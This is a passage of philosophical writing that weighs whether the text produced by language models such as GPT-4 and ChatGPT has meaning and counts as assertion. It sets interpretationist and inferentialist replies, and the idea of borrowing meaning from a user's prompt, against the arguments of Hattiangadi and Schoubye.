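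Defenders of the models can reject either premise. Lederman and Mahowald reason in the opposite direction, inferring from the apparent meaning of "Marion Starlight" that GPT-4 had an intention. Which way to argue depends on whether we are more confident that the text means something or that models lack intentions. A model's behaviour can help us decide. If it writes that a bat is stuck in the window and then recommends gloves and a call to a wildlife charity, an interpretationist has a good reason to say that it meant the animal by "bat".

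Inferentialists can reject the first premise. Arai and Tsugawa observe that Brandom explains mental content by the norms of language and not the other way round, so his theory can apply to models without first settling whether they have intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that relations among a system's own concepts could fix meaning, but Brandom's norms are social and don't consist in such relations. The problem with this reply is that the norms may belong only to the people who use the language. A model's sentence would then mean that the shop is open, but the model wouldn't have asserted it. Fenoglio would welcome that result, but Marchettoni's position requires more than meaningful sentences.

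A model's words might also borrow their meaning from the community, as people can use the name "Aristotle" without ever having met him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that such borrowing is possible. If Sita overhears the sentence about the bat and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat was meant, the original speaker's intention settles what she has reported. But when a model writes a new sentence about a bat, there may be no original speaker. The person who asked the question might fill that role. In discussing the word "tall", Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow an exception for outputs that are "piggy-backing on an antecedent user prompt". Chatbots nearly always respond to a prompt, so the exception could cover much of what they write. If someone asks in British English what is in the boot of her car, it is hard to believe that nothing settles what "boot" means in the answer.

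Their argument is therefore more persuasive about text that a model produces outside a conversation than about what it says in one. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, suggests caution about both, because philosophers built their theories of language around human speakers, and these theories often fit artificial systems badly.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't deny that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what models produce. They give the average height of a five-year-old boy as 102 to 109 centimetres and cite ChatGPT for the figure. If the figure were wrong, Sparrow and Flenady would say the mistake was Hattiangadi and Schoubye's, because ChatGPT never asserted anything.
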